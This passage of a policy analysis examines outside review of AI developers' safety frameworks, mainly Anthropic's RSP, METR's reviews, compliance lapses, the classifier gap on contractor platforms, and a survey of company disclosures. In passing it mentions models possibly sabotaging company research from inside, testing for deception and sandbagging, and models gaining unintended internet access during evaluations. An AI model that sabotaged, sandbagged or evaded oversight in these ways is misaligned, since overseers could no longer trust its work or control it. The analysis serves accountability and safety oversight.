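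This probably satisfies the first condition for mandatory review, though the wording leaves some room for argument. Section 3.6 applies to reports that cover a highly capable model, and Anthropic wrote in the policy that the threshold is meant to reflect its definition of such models. The policy counts the threshold as met when the company expects a doubling, even if it hasn't observed one. This part of the threshold concerns the company's pace of progress, so no single model can cross it alone. Anthropic could argue that no current model is highly capable, because its statement was about future models. But if a company could meet the threshold without having a highly capable model, the word "expect" would have little effect on when external review is required.

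The second condition has to be judged for each report. Anthropic could avoid mandatory review by publishing a report complete enough for readers to assess its conclusions. This seems unlikely after the November redactions, at least for the section on automated research. But those redactions were to METR's document and don't count as redactions to a Risk Report, so one of the four parties would still have to judge whether the next report meets the condition.

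The two conditions in section 3.6 also apply to Anthropic's plan, for models at this threshold, to publish Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one disinterested party. The passage listing this plan seems to go further because it doesn't mention redactions, but according to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere.

The duty doesn't apply to the August report, even if METR is right that the July models may already have crossed the threshold, because it depends on Anthropic's own conclusion. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. If it meets both conditions, at least one outside reviewer will have to see each section, including those on biological and chemical weapons. The duty doesn't cover the shorter analyses that Anthropic must publish between Risk Reports when it releases a significantly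 more capable model.

### Assessing four companies at once

A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument is likely to adopt its framing and may miss a danger that the developer never considered. After the pilot in 2025, METR said that outsiders should also make their own assessments, which might start from different ideas of what could go wrong. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know how much risk came from AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) working inside these companies.

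backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, describes the process. All four companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They also let METR review non-public evidence about the risks. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR was allowed to publish. They could therefore keep evidence from the public that METR had already used. METR stated that, except where the report explicitly noted it, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers of the November assessment of Anthropic got no such reassurance.

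METR (2025) had planned to assess each company as a whole rather than one model at a time, which makes sense for agents that work inside a company. METR's findings covered what harmful actions agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. Opportunity depends a lot on the company, since its staff decide what the agents can access and how closely to monitor them. A model that is fairly safe at a careful company could therefore be dangerous at a careless one. Staff may also use several models at once, including some the company never releases, which an assessment tied to a product launch could miss.

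Anthropic has also broadened its assessments. Its 2026 sabotage report covered a single model, whereas its Risk Reports cover all publicly available models and the riskier internal ones as of a given date. But such an assessment can go out of date as soon as the company gives its agents new permissions or starts using a new model.

### Why this is not compliance review

Whether a risk argument holds and whether a company kept its promises are separate questions, and the answers can come apart in either direction.

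A developer can break its safety policy and still be right that the risk is low. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had completed a set of evaluations three days later than its policy allowed, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal. If that was correct, a reviewer of its risk argument would have found little to object to, but a compliance reviewer would still have had to record the lapses. More serious lapses can also leave a developer's conclusion about risk unchanged. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and still rated the risk no higher than "low".

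A company can also comply with its safety policy and still reason poorly about risk. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish its reasoning about each threat, which it did in February 2026. In May, METR found the reasoning on automated research inadequate, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to convince its reviewers, so this was not a finding of noncompliance. Under the policy, Anthropic has also committed to a review of procedural compliance, separate from the external review of Risk Reports.

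The two kinds of review also need different evidence. Under the policy, Anthropic must give its board quarterly updates on staff reports of possible violations, and must not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. To check this, a reviewer would have to look at board papers and employment contracts, which someone assessing whether a model might help build a weapon has no reason to request.

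Reviewers may still come across evidence about compliance. Anthropic has to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds, so a reviewer who checks the reasoning also checks how the company applied its own rules. METR did this in November, when it found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. This showed that a duty to commission outside review may depend on a close judgment that the company makes about itself, though it was not a finding of a breach. METR's comparison of the public and private versions is also relevant to Anthropic's stated aim of making its Risk Reports "direct, candid, and informative".

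Risk Reports must also describe noteworthy cases in which safeguards deviated from those in the previous report. A reviewer who spends eleven weeks at the company might notice a deviation that the report leaves out, but this would be partly luck, because the reviewer is looking for weaknesses in an argument and has no list of promises to check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not have known if a safeguard described there had been switched off.

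## Checking whether a developer followed its framework

In a compliance review, an outside reviewer compares what a developer did with the safety framework in force at the time. The evidence comes from records, staff interviews, and the developer's systems. For each commitment, the reviewer concludes that the developer met it, that the developer didn't, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

The words "in force at the time" matter because a framework can change between two decisions made a few weeks apart. The third verdict is necessary because a reviewer faced with a vague promise or a missing log would otherwise have to guess. A good reviewer would specify which of these was the problem, so that the company knows whether to rewrite the promise or keep better logs.

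### Compliance, adequacy and outcomes

A compliance reviewer judges the developer against its framework as written, even where the framework seems foolish. An adequacy review assesses whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low. People easily confuse the two, partly because a change to the framework can change the compliance verdict even when the developer's behavior stays the same.

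Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy shows how a developer can change its framework to permit something an earlier version prohibited. Anthropic first committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Continuing without adequate protections would have broken the first policy but could comply with the newer one, unless Anthropic had a clear lead over its competitors or they all had strong protections of their own. A reviewer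 assessing whether the policy is adequate might well object to this change, but one checking only compliance can't mark Anthropic down for it.

Anthropic has promised a yearly third-party review of whether it follows its policy's "main procedural commitments". The review will not focus on "substantive outcomes", so it is narrower than a full compliance review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, required staff to write a report on the safeguards for a dangerous model. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough and share their decision with the board and the LTBT before going ahead. A reviewer can check all of these steps from paperwork. But the policy also required safeguards that would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and complete paperwork would not show whether they could.

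A good outcome also doesn't show that a company complied with its framework. In the table below, a dangerous model is one that could give someone real help in causing severe harm if its safeguards failed. The placements are based on the companies' own accounts, and the breach in the bottom left cell is only probable.

| | Dangerous model | Model not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Framework followed** | GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity and says it had the required safeguards in place before release | Anthropic's models in early May 2025: the company considered its basic protections sufficient for all of them |
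| **Framework not followed** | Anthropic's models from May 2025 onwards: biological-weapons classifiers did not cover contractors for eleven months | Anthropic's models in 2024: the company finished a set of evaluations three days late |

External testers can work out which column a model belongs in. To choose the row, somebody has to look at the company.

### What Anthropic found when it checked itself

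When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under that policy and published four ways it had fallen short of the full letter of the requirements. The verdicts below are the ones an outside reviewer would probably have reached from the facts Anthropic gave.

| What happened | Likely verdict | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff finished evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended | Not met | Anthropic extended the interval to six months and clarified how to measure it |
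| Staff replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy | Cannot be determined, because the policy didn't make clear whether this needed an amendment | Anthropic resolved the ambiguity |
| Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step | Not met | Anthropic began tracking such gaps systematically |
| Evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish a sixfold safety margin for further scaling | Not met | Anthropic dropped the fixed margin and asked for informal estimates |

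Anthropic's staff used the delay in the evaluations to get better at drawing out the model's abilities. A reviewer could note this and agree that it made the results more useful, but the verdict would still be "not met". The sixfold margin is more interesting because Anthropic had promised something it did not know how to do. It explained that it couldn't confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. A company is much better off learning this from a routine review than when a dangerous model is waiting for release.

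All four lapses on Anthropic's list were minor, and there may have been no worse ones. But Anthropic chose what to look for and how to grade it, and staff had already recorded at least one of the lapses in an internal report. The company also concluded that it needed a better way to track compliance, so it may not have been able to tell whether the list was complete.

### Was the Mythos risk discussion late?

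In spring 2026, outsiders disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its policy. The dispute concerned section 3.1 of version 3.0, which required the company to publish a discussion between its regular Risk Reports in two cases. When it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than any in the latest report, it had to discuss how that model affected the report's analysis. It also had to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significant risks "above and beyond" those of its public models.

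| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 takes effect, and Anthropic starts using Claude Mythos Preview internally |
| Some weeks before 7 April | A small group of outside partners starts using the model |
| 2 April | Version 3.1 takes effect |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model, says that more than 40 further organisations have access, and publishes its risk discussion |

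The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably failed to meet the first duty and that the second is unclear.

Whether Anthropic met the first duty depends on what "publicly deploy" means. If it covers any use outside Anthropic, as the post's author thinks it should, the discussion was due when the first partners got the model, and it came weeks late. Those partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, where a misbehaving model could have done a lot of damage. If the phrase covers only models that any member of the public can use, which one commenter thought was the natural meaning, Anthropic never publicly deployed Mythos Preview and this duty never arose. Anthropic was exactly on time if the 40 further organisations count as the public and the first partners don't, but the author found no principled reason for drawing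 the line there.

Anthropic's documents give some support to both readings. The system card for Mythos Preview cited the duty and stated that the model was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, as though the April release had triggered the duty. The commenter replied that this passage might be left over from an earlier card or from a plan for general release. A footnote in the 2025 policy also gives the narrow reading some support, because it contrasted deploying a model publicly with "limited deployments". But Anthropic rewrote the whole policy for version 3.0, which has neither that footnote nor a definition.

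The second duty depends on when Anthropic determined that the internal model posed significant extra risks. Anthropic published the discussion 42 days after internal use began, which was in time if it made the determination on about 8 March or later, or never made one. It rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models" and did not specify whether the increase was significant. Under the policy, any model in use for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically counted as posing significant extra risks. Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as working extensively as an autonomous agent comes close to that criterion. When the author asked Claude Opus 4.6, it answered that there was a strong case for a breach. The author was less convinced, partly because "significant" could refer to the size of the increase, and even if a very low risk rises, the increase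 may be small.

The defences of Anthropic in this discussion were guesses by the author and commenters, not replies from the company. Another commenter had lost patience with such defences and thought that a company should stop making ambiguous commitments if it doesn't want people to hold it to ones it never intended.

An outside reviewer would have to decide how much weight to give the company's own interpretation. Under version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the CEO settled unintended ambiguities, and under version 3.0 the officer still made judgement calls on interpretation. A reviewer who always accepted the officer's reading would almost never find a breach of an ambiguous clause, but one who ignored it might enforce a rule that the company never meant to adopt. It seems fair to accept a reading if the wording allows it and somebody wrote it down before the event, and to be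 much more sceptical of one that first appears after a complaint. Anthropic's records should show when each partner got access, who decided whether this was a public deployment, and when they decided it. Without those records, a reviewer should conclude that whether Anthropic met either duty cannot be determined, though the case that it was late is stronger for the first.

Anthropic has since reworded the section in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For internal models, the test is now whether the risks "significantly exceed" those of every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. This settles one of the arguments, because "significantly" now clearly describes the increase. The duty for internal models also now covers only misalignment and automated research, so a model that Anthropic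 kept in-house would no longer trigger it by being unusually good at biology. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as its latest on 2 December 2026, still doesn't define "publicly deploy" or set a deadline for the determination.

According to the post, a late document probably matters little for catastrophic risk in itself, but a company's record on simple checklists helps predict how it will handle harder decisions under the same time pressure. This is plausible, and probably the best reason to care about small lapses.

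### Eleven months without classifiers

The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards was far more serious. In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models protected by classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

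After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message sent on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 from the attack exercises, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised the dangerous conversations, because staff read only 92 transcripts.

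In a second incident, a few contractors abused their position by exploiting a flaw to obtain an access key and using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they could access included Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it found out from an outside tip.

#### Who could have found the gap

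Testing the model would almost certainly not have revealed the gap. External evaluators usually get either the public product, where the classifiers were working, or a version whose safeguards the developer has deliberately switched off. To find the gap, a reviewer of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report would have had to ask which users the report left out, because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms a source of risk when writing it. METR reviewed only the section on automated research. A purely procedural review could also have missed the gap if the right people had signed the right reports.

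The most promising check would have been a compliance review that included the systems. A reviewer could have listed every route by which people reach the models and compared the number of exchanges on each route with the number that the classifiers had screened. Searching the classifiers' logs for errors would not have worked, because the flag had also stopped the logging. The comparison would also have failed if the list had left out the contractor platforms, so the reviewer would have needed to get the list from engineers or billing records rather than from the safety team's documents.

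Anthropic believes the discovery makes it more likely that it has other, similar gaps. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right concern, and is struck by how long such mistakes last. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

#### Whether it was a breach

Version 2.2 was in force for most of the eleven months. Under it, models had to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, the stronger of two sets of protections against misuse, if they might significantly help people who have basic training make biological weapons. The standard required red-teaming to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, but only for generally accessible systems, which the contractor platforms were not.

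Anthropic would find it harder to show that it followed the standard's rule on trusted users. It could give such users a version with reduced safeguards if it had criteria for doing so and could demonstrate that other controls, such as vetting, access controls, monitoring and logging, provided equivalent assurance. On the contractor platforms, the vetting was often weak and the flagged traffic never reached any review mechanism. Unless Anthropic has records of other controls that made up for this, a reviewer should probably find that it did not meet the commitment. Anthropic could answer that the standard required it to make a convincing case for its safeguards, and that its CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer accepted one in good faith. But the case also had to map the ways somebody could misuse the models, and it is hard to see how that mapping was adequate when it left out 50,000 users.

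The gap was probably a breach until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and probably not one in the weeks that followed, although nothing about the platforms had changed. Under version 3.0, Anthropic planned to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections, and it had not weakened them since, because the gap had been there from the start. Anthropic also undertook to keep its practices in line with what its Risk Reports described, or else to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It reported the gap in August.

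### Changing the rule before breaking it

A company can also avoid a breach by amending its framework in time. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets out how well it must protect model weights from theft. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore no longer had to guard against the employees best placed to steal a model, though it still had to guard against others. When the change took effect, all of its models were still under the lower ASL-2 standard. Later that month, it released its first models with the stronger biological safeguards.

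Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. For biological weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it was worried about models sabotaging the company's work from inside, which doesn't usually require theft.

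The argument about sabotage seems sound. The one about biological weapons is weaker. Few people could steal the weights, but a single employee who did could put them online and give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic may be right that this is very unlikely.

A compliance reviewer would have to judge Anthropic's security after 14 May by the new text. The reviewer could also check whether the company followed its procedure for amendments: the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the LTBT, and the company publishes it before it takes effect. If all that happened, Anthropic complied. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. To find out, a reviewer would need the company's internal security assessments from early May 2025. It would be useful if reviewers routinely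 stated what their verdict would have been without a recent amendment. That verdict concerns what the company did, so it belongs in a compliance review, while an adequacy review would cover the merits of the narrower standard.

Anthropic changed another rule in May 2026. Version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" attackers to make new chemical or biological weapons. Since version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The timing of the change was awkward because the models might well have met the old threshold, in which case Anthropic had planned to extend its safeguards to a wider range of uses. Anthropic said the revision was meant to track the threat better. The new threshold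 is stricter in one respect, because it covers weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the old one covered only far more damaging weapons.

Mowshowitz now expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold, or otherwise get around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would like them to honour thresholds even then, because the point of an if-then commitment is to settle the response in advance. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, since otherwise nobody would risk writing strict ones, but he wants changes made in response to a pending event to meet a much higher bar. This seems right, because a company that loosens each rule just before it would apply will have a perfect compliance record even though its framework never constrained it.

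### Duties that begin when the company decides

A company can avoid some duties without amending its framework, because they depend on its own determinations. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model after it determines that the model poses the relevant risks. If it never makes that determination, the 30 days never begin, and on a literal reading it has complied. Similarly, Anthropic must promptly notify its board of a staff report of a possible violation if it determines that the report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk.

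Some reliance on the company's judgement is hard to avoid. If the 30 days began as soon as a model became riskier, Anthropic could be in breach for not publishing something nobody yet knew. But a company can also be unaware of an increased risk because it hasn't checked for one.

Version 2.2 handled this better, at least for the capability thresholds. Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it, so doing nothing counted against the company. It was ideally to finish the testing and make the decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. A reviewer could ask to see the report arguing that the model was far enough below the threshold. Under the 30-day rule, the company benefits from doing nothing, and there may be no such report.

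A reviewer could still establish what staff knew and when. Suppose test results from early March had convinced the responsible staff that Mythos Preview was much riskier than earlier models, but nobody recorded a formal determination until April. The reviewer could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had in effect made the determination in March, and that the discussion was late. If nobody had considered the question, the reviewer would have to mark the clause as literally "met", with a warning that the company can't break it by failing to consider the question. To fix this, the post on Mythos suggests requiring the determination before a model goes into internal use. A missing determination would then itself be a breach, and would be easy to spot.

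## What developers report about outside involvement

Most of the outside involvement that companies have reported under paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments concerns the risks of their models, and most of it is testing. Outside reviews of companies' own risk arguments have become more common since METR published its first such review in October 2025. No company is known to have published the result of an outside review of whether it followed its safety framework.

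The fullest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine companies from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The Institute couldn't verify what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were truthful, so the Index is better evidence of what companies claim than of what they did.

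### Five companies compared

The table separates what each company has promised from what the company or the outside party reports was done. The date beside each promise is the date of the document that contains it. "None found" refers to public evidence up to June 2026 unless the entry gives another date. The table omits Microsoft, Amazon and G42 because the Index doesn't cover them.

| Company | Model evaluation | Risk assessment review | Compliance review | Adequacy review |
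|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Promised: outside tests "as appropriate" (July 2026). Done: AISI tested Claude Opus 4.7 (by June 2026) | Promised: if two conditions are met, or if the LTBT asks (July 2026). Done: five METR reviews (October 2025 to November 2026) | Promised: about once a year, procedure only (July 2026). Done: none found (July 2026) | Promised: none found. Done: informal guidance from unnamed groups (by May 2025) |
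| **OpenAI** | Promised: outside tests where warranted (April 2025). Done: several organisations tested GPT-5.5 (by June 2026) | Promised: outside opinions are optional (April 2025). Done: METR's four-company assessment (February to March 2026) | Promised: security audits only (April 2025). Done: none found | None found |
| **Google DeepMind** | Done: three organisations tested Gemini 3.1 Pro (by June 2026) | Done: METR's four-company assessment (February to March 2026) | Promised: no audit clause (April 2026). Done: none found | None found |
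| **Meta** | Done: eight organisations tested Muse Spark or advised on tests (by June 2026) | Done: METR's four-company assessment (February to March 2026) | Promised: no audit clause (April 2026). Done: none found | None found |
| **xAI** | Done: none specified for Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Promised: intends to publish material for outside review (August 2025). Done: none found | Promised: intends to publish information on its adherence (August 2025). Done: none found | None found |

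The claim that nearly all outside involvement is testing was roughly right until late 2025, but it now needs a qualification because outside review of risk assessments is no longer rare among the leading companies. METR did all the completed reviews in the table, so that column would soon be out of date if METR ran out of money or access.

The Index gives a bleaker picture of this second column. One of its indicators is whether a company commissions independent experts to verify its dangerous-capability tests and judge its interpretation of the results. The Future of Life Institute entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. This looks too harsh, because METR had by then reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments. The researchers probably missed those reviews because they worked from the documents published with each company's main model, whereas METR reviewed separate reports. Still,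 a reader who looked only at system cards would have reached the same conclusion.

The adequacy column is nearly empty because developers seldom commission reviews of whether their frameworks are adequate. Outsiders can do such reviews without being commissioned. The Index's own experts graded the frameworks from public documents, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic thanked "the many external groups that provided invaluable guidance", without naming them or describing their criticisms. It also described the LTBT as an "external body", but the LTBT is hardly external, since it elects most of the company's board.

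### What companies disclose about testing

OpenAI gave the most detailed survey answers about testing. For GPT-5.5, it listed Apollo Research on deception and sandbagging, SecureBio on biology, Irregular on hacking, and the British and American government institutes on several risks. Gray Swan and FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks. Some testers got a version without the usual safety training. AISI also saw unpublished material on the safeguards, including the design of OpenAI's monitoring system. The longest continuous access any tester had before release was between two and three weeks.

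The answers also show that testers need OpenAI's approval to publish anything from the period before release, and that OpenAI has the final say on what goes into the system card. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the results. It named only METR and the two government institutes as having neither financial ties to it nor a material commercial dependency on it. The outside tests finished after OpenAI had made the model widely available to its own staff, so they could inform the public release but not the first weeks or months of internal use.

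Google DeepMind had Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis test Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave them a version without the filters relevant to their work. It also pays testers, and publishes its own high-level summary of their findings. In its survey answer, Anthropic named only AISI's cyber testing and referred readers to its system cards for the rest. The Future of Life Institute found no information on whether Anthropic's testers had financial or commercial ties to the company.

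A list of outside organisations can give the impression of more auditing than took place. Meta lists Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting firms, but Deloitte helped with biosecurity work such as threat modelling and experiment design. OpenAI lists METR, which had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to test it directly because it was short of capacity and prioritised a longer-term assessment of OpenAI's risks from automated research and loss of control.

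### What the survey asked about compliance

Six of the survey's questions were about outside testing before release, including the testers' independence, access and freedom to publish. None of the questions on testing, internal deployment or safety frameworks was about whether an outsider had checked that the company followed its framework. A company that had commissioned such a review would have had no obvious place to report it except a box for additional comments.

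The survey did ask companies to rate how far they had implemented their own frameworks.

| Company | Its own rating, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented |
| Meta | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | No framework published |

A compliance reviewer would test claims like these. Google DeepMind published the latest version of its framework on 17 April, three days before the survey went out, and answered that everything required by the policy and by the risks it had detected was in place. That may well be true, since much of the framework was older, but nobody outside the company is known to have checked. Companies that chose "substantially implemented" were asked to name the missing parts and say when they would be ready. Anthropic and Meta named no missing parts in their published answers.

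OpenAI rated itself lowest of the four companies with a framework, a year after publishing the version in question. It may have been further behind or just more candid, and self-ratings alone aren't enough to tell which. A scoring system that rewarded high self-ratings would put candid companies at a disadvantage.

The Index also asked a question close to compliance, which was whether the company had released the same version of its model that went through the final round of safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai answered that they had. Google DeepMind reported very minor changes after testing, which it had not mentioned in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The answer printed for OpenAI is identical to Google DeepMind's, including the mention of "3.1 Pro", so it is almost certainly a mistake in the Index.

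### Audit clauses in the frameworks

OpenAI has changed its audit promises a great deal. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations and the corresponding safeguards to check that it reported the results accurately. The auditors could either reproduce the findings or review the methods. An internal advisory group would set the schedule, and OpenAI's leadership or board could also request an audit.

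This committed OpenAI to letting outsiders check its reporting, whether or not a particular model seemed to need it. It was not a promise of compliance review, because an auditor could have confirmed every test score without asking whether OpenAI had followed its rules on who approves a release.

The April 2025 version, which the Future of Life Institute still listed as current in June 2026, lists the audits among the security controls for models that reach the "High" threshold. Third-party auditors are to check these controls regularly against relevant standards and the threats OpenAI has identified. OpenAI now promises outside testing of capabilities and safeguards when warranted, and its advisory group may ask for independent opinions before a release. The audit requirement has moved from the evaluations to security, and OpenAI has more discretion over outside work on the evaluations.

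The security audits are still worth having, because an auditor who examines access controls and logs does part of what a compliance reviewer would do. An auditor could in principle have checked some of the measures OpenAI described for GPT-6 Astra, such as encrypting saved copies of the model. The audits wouldn't cover whether staff ran the promised tests or whether the right people approved the release.

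Anthropic made a similar distinction in version 2.2 of its RSP. Its basic security standard called for "mandatory external reviews" and for outside validation such as SOC 2, a common type of report in which an independent accountant examines a company's data controls. Outside security checks are routine in the software industry, and large customers often ask for them. This may help explain why security is the part of safety frameworks where companies seem most comfortable with auditors.

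The other frameworks in the table contain weaker commitments. The Future of Life Institute found no internal or external audit function in Google DeepMind's or Meta's framework. Google DeepMind had earlier assigned an internal council to periodically review how the company carried out its framework, and Meta has an internal governance team that reviews its risk management. xAI's framework has no audit clause either, but the company intends to publish redacted information about its adherence for the public and for third-party review. If xAI did this in enough detail, outsiders could check some of its adherence without being invited, though only from evidence xAI had selected.

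### Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments

Anthropic explains on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages, how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, including those from Seoul. The version of 23 July 2026 lists nine kinds of risk assessment. Several involve outsiders. Experts help identify threats, attack the models and test the rules on acceptable use, and AISI, its American counterpart and METR have carried out "additional testing and evaluation". The page also mentions independent assessors who examine the company's cybersecurity. It doesn't mention the yearly review of compliance that Anthropic promises in its RSP.

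Some of the page's wording makes outside involvement sound firmer than it is. The page describes Risk Reports as "subject to review by independent external parties", but the RSP requires such review only in some cases. The page also lists METR only among the organisations that test and evaluate models, although METR's most important work for Anthropic over the previous year had been reviewing the company's arguments.

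The last item on the list is certification under ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic introduces it as one of the certifications that "provide independent validation of our risk frameworks". Readers could easily think this means someone has checked whether Anthropic follows the RSP.

The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must assess risks, decide how to treat them, carry out internal audits, have management review the results, and correct any problems. Before awarding a certificate, an outside auditor examines documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the system exists and works in practice. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers.

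This certification audit is an outside check and uses some of the same methods as a compliance review. But the auditor compares the company with the standard, which applies to organisations of every kind and doesn't require, for example, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months or showing the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. An auditor might treat the RSP as one of the company's own policies and check a few of its procedures, but the public couldn't learn from the certificate which procedures the auditor checked or what the auditor found.

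The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards illustrates the difference. The standard doesn't require a company to run a biology classifier on every platform where contractors use its models. An auditor could correctly find that Anthropic had sound procedures for assessing risks and correcting errors, even if a classifier was switched off on a platform that nobody had thought to include. The certificate is some evidence that Anthropic has the records and responsibilities that make compliance possible, but very weak evidence that it kept any particular promise in the RSP.

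In response to paragraph VIII, the page covers the risks of models well but gives little information about whether Anthropic follows its safety framework. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence stating whether the promised review has taken place.

### Two promises of compliance review

Anthropic had already promised a compliance review "on approximately an annual basis" in version 2.2 of its RSP, in May 2025. The promise probably dates from the October 2024 rewrite, because the changelog entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 don't mention it. The Future of Life Institute was therefore wrong to describe the clause in version 3.2 as a positive change from Anthropic's previous commitments.

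*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a response to the October 2024 version of the policy, argued that the new version left so much to procedure that procedural checks had become very important, yet the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer still made the main decisions. In its view, a more ambitious approach would have included strong third-party auditing.

Anthropic kept the promise in the February 2026 rewrite, with small changes. By version 3.4, it had dropped a remark that it expected to revise the exact list of commitments for review, and had made regular internal reviews a separate item. The restriction to procedure is the same in both versions.

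Anthropic also weakened a related promise. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it was to release information periodically about internal reports of possible non-compliance. Under version 3.4, it "may provide public notice" of a report that it has found to be substantiated and to involve a material safety risk. Version 3.4 partly makes up for this by requiring Risk Reports to describe noteworthy deviations in the company's safeguards. But a procedural lapse, such as the wrong person approving a decision, isn't necessarily a deviation in a safeguard.

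The clause on compliance review does not list the "main procedural commitments" that the reviewer should check, set rules on the reviewer's independence or access, or require anyone to publish the findings or even announce that a review took place. The rules for outside review of Risk Reports are much more detailed.

The clause also covers only "this policy", meaning the RSP. In December 2025, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute, that framework covers hacking and harmful manipulation, which the RSP does not. A reviewer could therefore find that Anthropic fully complied with the RSP without checking its commitments on either risk.

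G42 is the only other company known to have promised an outside check of this kind. It is unclear whether G42 has commissioned one, who would carry it out, or whether the public would see the result.

### Whether Anthropic's review took place

No public account of a completed compliance review at Anthropic, or name of a reviewer, has turned up. A review may still have taken place, because the clause would allow Anthropic to commission one and keep it entirely private.

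One possible hint comes from AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, which mentions that Anthropic had informally provided information about the use of its whistleblowing system in an "RSP review with METR". A compliance reviewer would examine matters like how staff report violations and what happens to their reports. But METR is known for reviewing Anthropic's risk arguments, and the phrase may refer to one of those reviews, so it is too vague to count as evidence that Anthropic kept its promise.

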